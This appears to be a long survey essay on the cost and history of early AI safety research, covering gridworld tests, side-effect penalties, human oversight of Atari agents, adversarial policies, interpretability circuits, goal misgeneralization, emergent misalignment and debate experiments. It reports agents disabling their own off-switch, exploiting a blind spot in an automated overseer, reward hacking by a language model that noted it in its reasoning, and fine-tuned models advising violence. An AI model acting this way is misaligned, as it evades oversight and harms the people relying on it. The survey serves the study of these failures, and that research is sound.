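Leike and colleagues trained two recent agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the games. In four of the games, both agents earned a high reward but a poor hidden score. In a test of robustness, the agents learned to cross a bridge over lava and then faced a board on which the lava had moved by one cell. They averaged −78.5 and −72.5, where a safe crossing earns about 40. A2C also learned to press a button that disabled its own off-switch. Rainbow ignored the button, as Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI had predicted for agents of its type in a 2016 theoretical paper that needed no computers.

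One remedy for damage like the cornered box is to penalise side effects, but then somebody has to list them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, looked for a penalty that needs no list. They gave the agent a set of extra goals, chosen at random, and had it keep track of how well it could still achieve each one. An action costs more the more it changes these abilities, compared with doing nothing:

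adjusted reward = reward − λ × (total change in abilities) / (total ability after doing nothing)

Suppose there are two extra goals, and after doing nothing the agent could earn 10 points on one and 6 on the other. Pushing the crate into the corner lowers these to 7 and 5. The total change is 4, so with the paper's λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 4 / 16, or about 0.17. If the push changed each number by only half a point, the penalty would be about 0.04. Finishing the task ends the episode and reduces both numbers to zero, so the penalty is λ. If the reward for finishing is 1, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

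The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escapes being switched off gains ability. An agent penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch. The full method got the best outcome in all five test games, while an ordinary learner pushed the crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled the off-switch. In one game, as few as five random goals were enough. But the full method relied on a perfect model of the game and looked nine moves ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

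Both approaches leave an agent free to make mistakes while it learns. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn a game without making a single catastrophic mistake. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game and blocked any catastrophic action, such as steering the Pong paddle into a forbidden zone. The team trained a small network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and used it in place of the person for the next 12 to 24 hours.

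In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent with oversight learned to play well and caused no catastrophes, while agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, oversight cut deaths by a factor of 50 but did not eliminate them. An agent can score more in Road Runner by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that the Blocker failed to prevent its death if it waited in the top right corner. In effect, the agent had found an adversarial example by trial and error. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

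They also tried penalizing the Pong agent for catastrophes without blocking them, but it never quite stopped causing them. Once the agent avoided the forbidden zone, it no longer saw examples of the mistake, and further training overwrote what it had learned. The probability that it would choose a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. When the team switched off both learning and random action selection, the agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions.

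In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to exploit the weaknesses of simulated robots that OpenAI had already taught to play simple sports. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent by lying on the ground throughout, in odd positions that made the runner fall over.

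To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner. The runner then won 99 per cent of games against the adversary, though it did worse than before against an ordinary blocker. The adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's wins to about 10 per cent, but a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping it. The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where an adversary that falls over loses. Adversaries beat one humanoid wrestler easily but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others.

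### What the studies cost and who did them

| Study | Where they worked | Model | Computing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Google, New York University, Montreal, Facebook | Small digit networks, AlexNet, a network with a billion weights | Under an hour on a laptop for a digit network (estimate) | Fooled the networks on every picture tried |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Google | Digit networks with up to 1,600 units per layer | Hours on one GPU (estimate) | 89.4% error on altered digits, 17.9% after adversarial training |
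| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016 | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Small image, text and speech networks | Donated Titan X cards, about 2 hours per photo classifier (estimate) | Ranked familiar above unfamiliar photographs 95% of the time |
| Olah and colleagues, 2017 | Google | GoogLeNet, already trained | Seconds per picture on one GPU (estimate) | Pictures of what neurons detect, with no headline number |
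| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | DeepMind | Agents with two layers of 100 units | About an hour per run on one processor core (estimate) | High reward but poor hidden score in four games |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2017 | Oxford, Stanford | Atari agents and a small classifier | 12 to 24 hours of training after 4.5 hours of human oversight | No catastrophes in two games out of three |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Oregon State, Berkeley | Tables of values, no neural network | About a minute per trial on a laptop (estimate) | Best outcome in all five games |
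| Gleave and colleagues, 2019 | Berkeley | Adversaries for pretrained robots | 8 hours on 4 processor cores per adversary | Won 86% of games, against 47% for an ordinary opponent |

The estimates come from the size of each network and the number of training steps. Hendrycks and Gimpel's photo classifier, for example, took about 20 quadrillion operations to train, around 1/24 as many as AlexNet. Training it on a K80 rented from Amazon in 2016 would have cost less than $4. Turner's agent made about 120,000 moves per trial and updated 31 tables after each move, which is little work for any computer.

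Tuning and failed runs made the true costs higher. Gleave and colleagues give enough detail to estimate a fuller cost for their work. Training one adversary took 32 core-hours, or about $1.60 if a rented processor core cost 5 cents an hour. They trained five adversaries for each of 11 victims, tried 100 combinations of settings beforehand, and repeated that search for their defence experiments. The total is around 8,200 core-hours, or roughly $400, which even AI Impacts could have afforded.

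Four of the eight studies came from Google, DeepMind or teams with many Google staff, and for these the hardware used in the final run may not have been the most important resource. Szegedy's co-author Ilya Sutskever had helped to build AlexNet. Google had trained the team's billion-weight network in 2012 on 1,000 machines over three days, and nobody outside the company could have repeated that part of the study. At DeepMind, Leike and colleagues used Rainbow the month after other DeepMind staff had published it, and they thank its lead author, Matteo Hessel, for feedback. They also report that the agents needed a good deal of tuning to earn even the visible reward on such tiny boards.

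Goodfellow's advantage was his experience with the software. As a student at Montreal, before joining Google, he helped write Theano and led the development of Pylearn2, a library built on it. He used both for the adversarial study, but they were publicly available, so a well-trained student elsewhere could have done the same work on one graphics card.

Students and small institutes produced the other four. Hendrycks was an undergraduate when he did his study, and Turner and Gleave were doctoral students. FHI and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, helped fund the human-intervention study. CHAI supported Turner, and its researchers also did much of the work on adversarial policies.

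These groups built on hardware and software that companies had given away. Nvidia donated Hendrycks's graphics cards, Saunders and colleagues used OpenAI's Gym and its published agents, and Turner took one of his games from DeepMind. Gleave and colleagues used robots that OpenAI had already trained, which mainly saved them time. Those robots had been trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, 34 to 68 times as many as an adversary needed. Training one at the same speed as an adversary would have cost $55 to $110 and taken 11 to 23 days on four processor cores, assuming it worked the first time.

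All four of these studies date from 2016 or later, though anyone could already afford to work with the digit networks of 2013. By then, Gym and TensorFlow had come out, and the Future of Life Institute had begun making grants in 2015. In 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of problems that people could study in existing systems. Hendrycks and Gimpel, Saunders and colleagues, and Turner and colleagues all cite it. The dates are not enough to separate the effects of better tools, new money and an agreed list of questions.

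MIRI, Ought and AI Impacts do not appear in the table, but Max Harms and others at MIRI helped design one of DeepMind's games, in which an agent behaves well only while a supervisor is watching. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on the human-intervention study at Stanford, later founded Ought. People near the independent charities therefore knew about this kind of research, and some of them helped with it. The eight well-known successes show that a group with a few thousand dollars and one capable student could publish neural-network safety research from 2016 onwards, and probably earlier, but not how many small groups tried something similar and gave up.

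### Were these toy problems?

Handwritten digits, Pong and boards of a hundred cells are far simpler than any system that could endanger many people. A sceptic could say that the charities lost nothing by ignoring this work, because researchers can learn little about advanced AI from toy problems. On that view, cheap hardware hardly mattered, since only expensive experiments would have been worth doing.

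Leike and colleagues replied that their games were "minimal safety checks", since an algorithm that behaves badly in a simple environment is unlikely to behave well in a more complicated one. They accepted that passing the tests would not prove an algorithm safe. They also expected their agents, A2C and Rainbow, to fail the tests with a hidden score, because neither was designed to handle them. The failures were therefore unsurprising, and the games were useful mainly because they defined vague concerns precisely. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability and the problem of supervising systems on tasks too large for people to check, because they found these harder to turn into gridworlds.

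The games have stayed in use longer than the agents first tested on them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them first among its benchmarks for single agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the games to modern language models without explaining the goal. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was doing so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out that it should complete laps.

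Some of the low scores probably reflect confusion rather than gaming of the reward. A weaker Qwen model improved its hidden boat-race score from −9 to 22 when told that it was supposed to complete laps, though the Thinking version scored 48 without that help. Confusion could also make a model look safe, as when Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well in the off-switch game because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect. The training experiments are more convincing evidence of gaming. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights directly on the visible reward, which rose while the hidden score failed to improve and sometimes fell. They argue that small environments are useful because researchers can produce the failure on demand, which is impractical with the largest commercial models. The boards still cost little to run, but budget limits restricted their runs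 with the largest model.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) starts with five of the boards and adds versions set in office work, including a database migration and a compliance review. The same conflict between a visible reward and an unstated wish can arise in both settings, which somewhat supports DeepMind's claim that the boards captured real problems.

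If adversarial examples arise because small errors add up across many inputs, a larger image gives an attacker more inputs to alter, and the flaw should not disappear as networks grow. Szegedy and colleagues found it in networks ranging from a one-layer digit classifier to a network with a billion weights. Google's hardware strengthened the evidence, because a student with only the digit networks could not have ruled out that the flaw was limited to small models. The one-step attack is still in use, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to image data sets.

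Gleave and colleagues likewise found their attack more successful against humanoid robots than against simpler four-legged ones, whose opponents had fewer joints to move. The weakness was first demonstrated for a few hundred dollars. By 2023 Gleave and others had applied the approach to KataGo, an open program that plays Go better than any person, and their adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a series of later papers on adversarial policies.

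Hendrycks and Gimpel's method remained in use mainly as a baseline for later methods. Within a year, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) presented a better detector. When the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the original method also accepted 34.7 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while the new one accepted 4.3 per cent. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and their baseline was still not trivial to beat five years later.

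The remedies tested on agents have a weaker record than the flaws. Saunders and colleagues worked out for themselves why their scheme would not scale:

human time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In the Pong experiment in "Trial without Error", a person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, and one frame in 166 showed a catastrophe. The Blocker, a model trained to take over from the person, needed 120 catastrophes to learn from, which took about 4.4 hours to collect. The better the agent behaves, the longer a person has to watch to collect enough mistakes. If an agent caused only one catastrophe in 100,000 frames, collecting 120 would take 111 days. "Trial without Error" estimated that a harder Atari game would take at least a year of watching.

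Human intervention did find a use in robotics, where a person can briefly take over the controls and the robot learns from the correction. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites the Atari study among its predecessors. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as the final safeguard. This reduces the human labour, but the automatic overseer may miss something, as the first Blocker did in Road Runner.

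Turner and colleagues could only speculate that their penalty would work outside small games. In 2020, Turner and others got a version to work with neural networks in a larger simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life. The penalty was also part of his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and automatically adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, with a statistical guarantee on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. The method has remained mostly a research topic for seven years, which is a long time for a safety method.

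The criticism that this research studied toy models applies least to feature visualisation. That work used GoogLeNet, which had won the leading image-recognition contest in 2014 and whose weights were free to download. Olah and others later traced circuits, groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable task, in the same network.

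## Later discoveries made in models that already existed by 2019

Some of the best-known findings about neural networks from 2020 to 2023 came from models that anyone could have downloaded, or small networks that anyone could have trained, by 2019. Hardware prices and closed models therefore can't explain why nobody made these findings sooner. For each of the four cases below, we can estimate when the model design, weights, test environment and affordable hardware had all become available.

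### Circuits in an image network

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to explain GoogLeNet by reading its weights. Feature visualisation had already produced pictures of what single neurons respond to. The team, then at OpenAI, traced how those neurons connect in circuits.

Their simplest example is a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Each neuron takes input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. The positive weights trace out a curve, so the neuron responds when the earlier layer detects short pieces of curve in the right places. Pieces at the opposite angle have negative weights and suppress the response. To test this explanation, the team set all the weights by hand to match it, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

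In a more elaborate circuit, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways, which suppress each other over several layers, and then combines them in neurons that respond to both. Another circuit contains a car detector that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The team thought this saved neurons, since few photographs require both signals. But it makes the weights much harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

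The team saw the same curve detectors in AlexNet and VGG, whose weights people could download by 2014. Reading weights takes almost no computation, and a single gaming graphics card can produce the pictures, so at least the curve part of the study could have been done about six years before it came out.

The main requirement was labour. Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, and 2,000 hours is about a year's work for one person. Olah began trying to read the weights in 2018, and the team had expected to find a mess.

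### How GPT-2 picks a name

GPT-2 usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out much of how the smallest version of GPT-2 does this. Most of them were at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit founded in 2021. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, had previously worked at MIRI.

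The team studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. The team found that the model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

Their main method, path patching, finds out which heads produce the gap:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names.
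2. Run the original again, but replace one head's output with its output from the copy, and only along the route under study, such as the direct route to the final answer.
3. Measure how far the gap shrinks. A large drop means that the head was supplying information about the names along that route.
4. Repeat for every head, then look for the earlier heads that influence the important ones.

"Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. In a sentence that contains "John" twice and another name once, some heads detect the repetition. Others pass this information to the "name movers", which then attend to the other name and copy it to the end of the sentence. Tests confirmed that the name movers copy. For over 95 per cent of names, the name a head attended to was among its top five outputs, compared with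 less than 20 per cent for an average head.

When the team switched off every head outside the circuit, the gap was still 87 per cent of its normal size. But when they disabled all the name movers in the full model, the gap fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads that normally do something else took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set they found produced a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap, so the explanation is incomplete. It also leaves out the layers between the attention layers, which the model needs for the task.

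The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle makes Mary a repeated name too, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time instead of 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this failure without knowing the circuit.

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in February 2019, three years and nine months before the study. Patching all 144 heads on 1,000 sentences would take roughly ten minutes on a GTX 1080 Ti. Researchers still use the same model and task to test new methods, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

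### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained the whole of a tiny network, a one-layer transformer with roughly 227,000 weights that learns addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, returning to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7.

The team trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 passes and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes, accuracy on the new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

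The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. Adding two numbers then means adding two rotations, and standard trigonometric identities do this with multiplications and additions. For each possible answer c, the network computes approximately

score for c = sum of cos(2πk × (a + b − c) / 113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For the right answer every cosine equals 1, so the score is 5 if all five terms count equally. One term alone would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998. With all five terms it gets only about 1.4, because the other four cosines add only about 0.4.

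Several tests support this account. A formula with only these five frequencies reproduced 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. They also found that during training the network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the rotation method while still relying on memory. Accuracy jumped only in the last stage, as weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

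The grokking experiment was possible by the end of 2017, because the transformer and AdamW, the update rule the team used, both date from that year. By the formula OpenAI used for AlexNet, one training run takes about 1/850 as much arithmetic as training AlexNet, and would have cost less than a dollar in rented GPU time even in 2013. But nobody reported grokking until 2022. A sensible researcher who saw no progress on new sums for thousands of passes through the training data would have stopped the run.

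### The wrong goal in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran skilfully to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

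The reward was correct throughout, because the agent earned points only for the coin. In the boat race in DeepMind's gridworlds, by contrast, the reward was faulty. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do a lot of damage, whereas one that has lost its skill will usually just get stuck.

The team found the same thing in other games. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained where keys were scarce and chests plentiful kept collecting keys it did not need. In CoinRun, the agent's two parts had learned different goals. The part that estimates future reward gave its highest value to standing beside the end wall, but when the team made the wall passable, the part that chooses moves took the agent straight through it in all 114 trials.

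Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication, in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. An agent often bumps into the coin by accident, so success rates can mislead. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for the baseline agent.

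Each run took about 30 hours on a V100, which would have cost about $92 at Amazon's 2017 price. The learning algorithm dates from 2017 and the network design from 2018. OpenAI released CoinRun in December 2018 and, a year later, the version that the team modified.

| Finding | Last ingredient to arrive | When | Published | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve circuits | Weights of AlexNet or VGG | 2013–2014 | March 2020 | Seconds per picture |
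| Name circuit | Weights of GPT-2 small | February 2019 | November 2022 | Minutes per sweep of all heads |
| Addition on a circle | AdamW | End of 2017 | January 2023 | Under $1 per run |
| Wrong goal | CoinRun | December 2018 | May 2021 | $92 per run |

### Why these findings came later

The dates rule out hardware and access as the reason for the delays, but a small charity might still have been unable to make the discoveries in 2015 or 2019. For most of the period, only the first of the four was possible, because the other three depended on work from 2017 or later.

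Researchers in 2019 also lacked some of the methods that Wang's team used. Path patching extends a technique that Vig and colleagues first applied to language models in 2020, and the team also relied on a description of transformer circuits that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2021. Developing these methods probably took little compute, since Elhage's team worked mostly with transformers of one or two layers, and a group that had started earlier might have invented them earlier. But the people who did invent them were mostly full-time researchers at well-funded organisations, who could spend years on work with no obvious product.

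Researchers also had less reason to ask these questions at the time. Nanda and colleagues wanted to understand why large models sometimes acquire abilities abruptly, which became a prominent puzzle only as models grew. In 2018 it was also unclear that transformers would become the dominant architecture. Two of the main text models released that year, ULMFiT and ELMo, were recurrent networks, and a safety group might reasonably have spent two years studying the internals of one of them.

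Hindsight also makes the inference look stronger than it is, because all four projects were listed for having worked. Nobody has counted the people who examined the weights of an image network in 2015 and gave up. A beginner could easily have failed because some neurons have several unrelated meanings, which Olah and colleagues called a major challenge.

The delay with CoinRun is the hardest to explain away, because the idea came from the safety community. People had discussed the underlying worry in public since 2016. In 2019 "Risks from Learned Optimization", by Hubinger and others including Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, set it out at length, and Matthew Barnett proposed the game with keys and chests on the Alignment Forum. A few runs would have cost less than a plane ticket. Yet the experiment happened only after AI Safety Camp, a programme that assembles teams of newcomers for short projects,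 brought together most of the eventual authors. The delay was short, perhaps eighteen months from the release of the version they used, but it seems to reflect a shortage of people ready to turn an idea into a working experiment.

### A small model of 2019 and a small model of 2025

Adding more recent discoveries to the list whenever they appear in small models can be a mistake, as emergent misalignment shows. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that after they trained GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to write insecure computer code, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it advised violence and said that AI should enslave people.

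Later that year Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 500 million weights by training them on bad advice instead of code. GPT-2 came in versions with 355 million and 774 million weights, so 2019 hardware could have run the experiment.

But the two models, though similar in size, differ greatly in how much training they received. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text come to around 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), at about four characters each. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models that Turner's team used, reports training the Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the smallest version was trained on all of them, it was trained on about 1,800 times as much text as GPT-2's dataset contained. That training would have taken about 110,000 times as much computation as AlexNet's and more than a third as much as AlphaGo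 Zero's. On the V100s of 2017, it would have cost over $1 million.

A group that downloads such a model gets all this free. In 2019 no such model existed, and no small group could have paid to make one. Qwen's developers had also trained it to act as a helpful assistant, whereas GPT-2 only continued text and so had no trained good behaviour for fine-tuning to destroy. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues report very little of the effect in GPT-3.5, a far more capable model than GPT-2. They think a model has to infer the bad intention behind its training examples and apply it elsewhere, which a weak model would be unlikely to do.

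### Do findings in small models carry over?

The four discoveries would matter less for safety if each described only the network it came from. Olah and colleagues suspected that similar circuits form in many networks, but called their evidence anecdotal. If they were wrong, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small to organisms that biologists study in the hope of learning about other species. In a first look at the next larger GPT-2, they found that a few heads again had most of the direct influence on the answer, but not all of those heads attended to the names.

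Even tiny networks can solve one problem in different ways. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), later work found that networks can learn modular addition by another algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", and can run several algorithms in parallel. The method of investigation may carry over to other networks more than the particular circuit does.

Emergent misalignment has since been used to test the same question, with conflicting results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two random seeds each. They then had every model complete 240 neutral sentences. When a sentence began with being betrayed by someone trusted, a large model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote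 about going after the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 models became reliably worse than their comparison versions, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others, including one with 30 billion, became worse with only one seed. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, produced emergent misalignment in a model with 3 billion weights. They trained one copy each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, and between 27 and 35 per cent of the copies' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They traced part of the cause to attention heads, three of which ranked among the five most important in every copy. When they replaced the top five heads' contributions in the finance copy with those of the original model,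 misaligned answers fell from 51 to 12.5 per cent. That test used only nine questions, and all three copies came from the same model, so it is weak evidence about whether larger models rely on similar heads.

The training data probably explains much of the disagreement, because bad advice is closer to the behaviour being tested than faulty code is. Size still seems to matter, though, since the correlation with size rose to 0.90 when Schreiber and Goldstein switched to medical data.

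The effect is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) regards it as robust across model families and sizes, but warns that the reported rates depend on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the cut-off scores. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, especially a small one, and a grader may mistake this for malice. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post on LessWrong, describes an answer that a grader marked as misaligned when the model just didn't know much about electrical outlets.

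Carelessly constructed data can also mislead researchers working with larger models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a model with 14 billion weights and at first found that 40 examples of good financial advice cured it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared.

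A small group that finds a behaviour in a small model can study it cheaply and ask someone with more hardware to check it in a large one, but if the behaviour doesn't appear, the group learns very little. Someone with a single graphics card who tried the insecure-code experiment would have been testing models in which it has no consistent effect, and could reasonably have dropped the subject.

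## Safety questions for which the models of the time were too weak

Studying some safety questions requires a program that can argue sensibly in English. These questions include how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, and whether they could tell if it misled them. No such program existed in 2017, so researchers could not buy or download one.

Several researchers tried to study supervision anyway. They had to replace either the language or the machines.

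### Debate on handwritten digits

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

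Counting prime numbers shows how a debate could help a judge check an answer that the judge could not work out alone. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a million and how many of those are below 500,000. The judge cannot count that many. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent picks that half. The first debater then splits it in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the two disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only small steps can settle any question in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

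"AI safety via debate", a 2018 paper from OpenAI, proposed debates in ordinary language but noted that dialogue programs were still far from human performance. The method also needed debaters more capable than the judge, and existing systems were mostly weaker than people. The researchers therefore ran experiments that didn't use language and gave the debaters information that the judge lacked.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. An honest debater argued for the right digit and a dishonest one for a wrong digit. They took turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke until the judge had four or six, and the judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The dishonest debater won if the judge chose the wrong digit for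 any of the nine possible lies.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to switch digits | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar must commit to one digit, the honest debater can pick pixels that rule out that digit instead of having to rule out all nine wrong digits at once. Most of the lies that still succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have refuted an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 has ink, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only inked pixels.

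The debaters' moves were chosen by a search program rather than a neural network. For each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and consulted the judge on each. The program stood in for debaters that had already learned to play almost perfectly, so the experiment could not test whether training produces honest debaters. The six-pixel games needed roughly 30 billion runs of the judge, about twice the arithmetic needed to train AlexNet. That would have cost a few hundred dollars in rented GPU time, which a small charity could have paid.

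*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the results of an earlier debate experiment with images promising, but left open whether debate would work when statements are hard to check or when the debaters are better at persuasion than the judge is at resisting it. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík then used debate to train an image classifier. This experiment also used images and could not answer either question.

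### People in place of machines

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote that real debates in natural language were well beyond the AI systems of the day. They proposed using people as the debaters as well as the judge. The experiments would need no machine learning and would test whether people are good enough judges, a question that better models could not settle. They suspected that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, so a careful judge would reach better answers than she could alone, while a biased one might become more biased.

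Researchers had already tried debate informally with people. In one game, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was in front of a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller regions of the photograph. But the judge could also win by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent lies quickly. A machine might not find this hard, so a result that depended on this trick might not carry over to AI.

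Debates between experts went worse at first. In one about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the liar, because the honest expert never noticed a misunderstanding about the question. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions along the way.

Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit, worked with people because it considered machine learning "not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning" (*What we do and why*, 2019). It called its method of splitting up hard questions factored cognition. As of July 2018, it had run only informal tests with one user at a time (Ought, 2018). Its December 2018 update describes two web apps, Mosaic and Relay, that it was building for experiments with human participants.

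In the 2019 version of the experiment, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, and one was lying. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer. These chains of questions grew quickly. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments across 22 people, and never produced an answer.

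Ought (2020) tried a simpler design. Experts wrote 24 true and 25 false claims about 49 film reviews and backed each claim with an argument of subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges then rated single steps of the argument without seeing the rest, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed. Under this strict rule, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66 per cent of the time if judges accept each sound step 90 per cent of the time.

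Ought's method was right 55 per cent of the time when given the claim alone, hardly better than calling every claim false. Adding quotations raised this to 65 per cent, and adding subclaims as well raised it to 69 per cent. With both, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought had chosen the cut-off scores after seeing the data, and another plausible choice gave 59 per cent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Wei Dai commented on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the results did not seem very conclusive.

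Ought also fine-tuned GPT-2, the best language model it could get, to split up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. It then looked up the parts on Google and combined the answers. The system got about 30 per cent of these questions right. On estimation problems, such as how many cells there are in a certain frog, GPT-2's steps matched those of people 15 per cent of the time. That figure may slightly understate how well it did, since there is often more than one good way to split a problem. Ought regarded the results as weak evidence that the approach was promising. It had the model's weights and could afford to fine-tune them, so neither price nor access explains why it kept using people.

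### GPT-2 and human preferences

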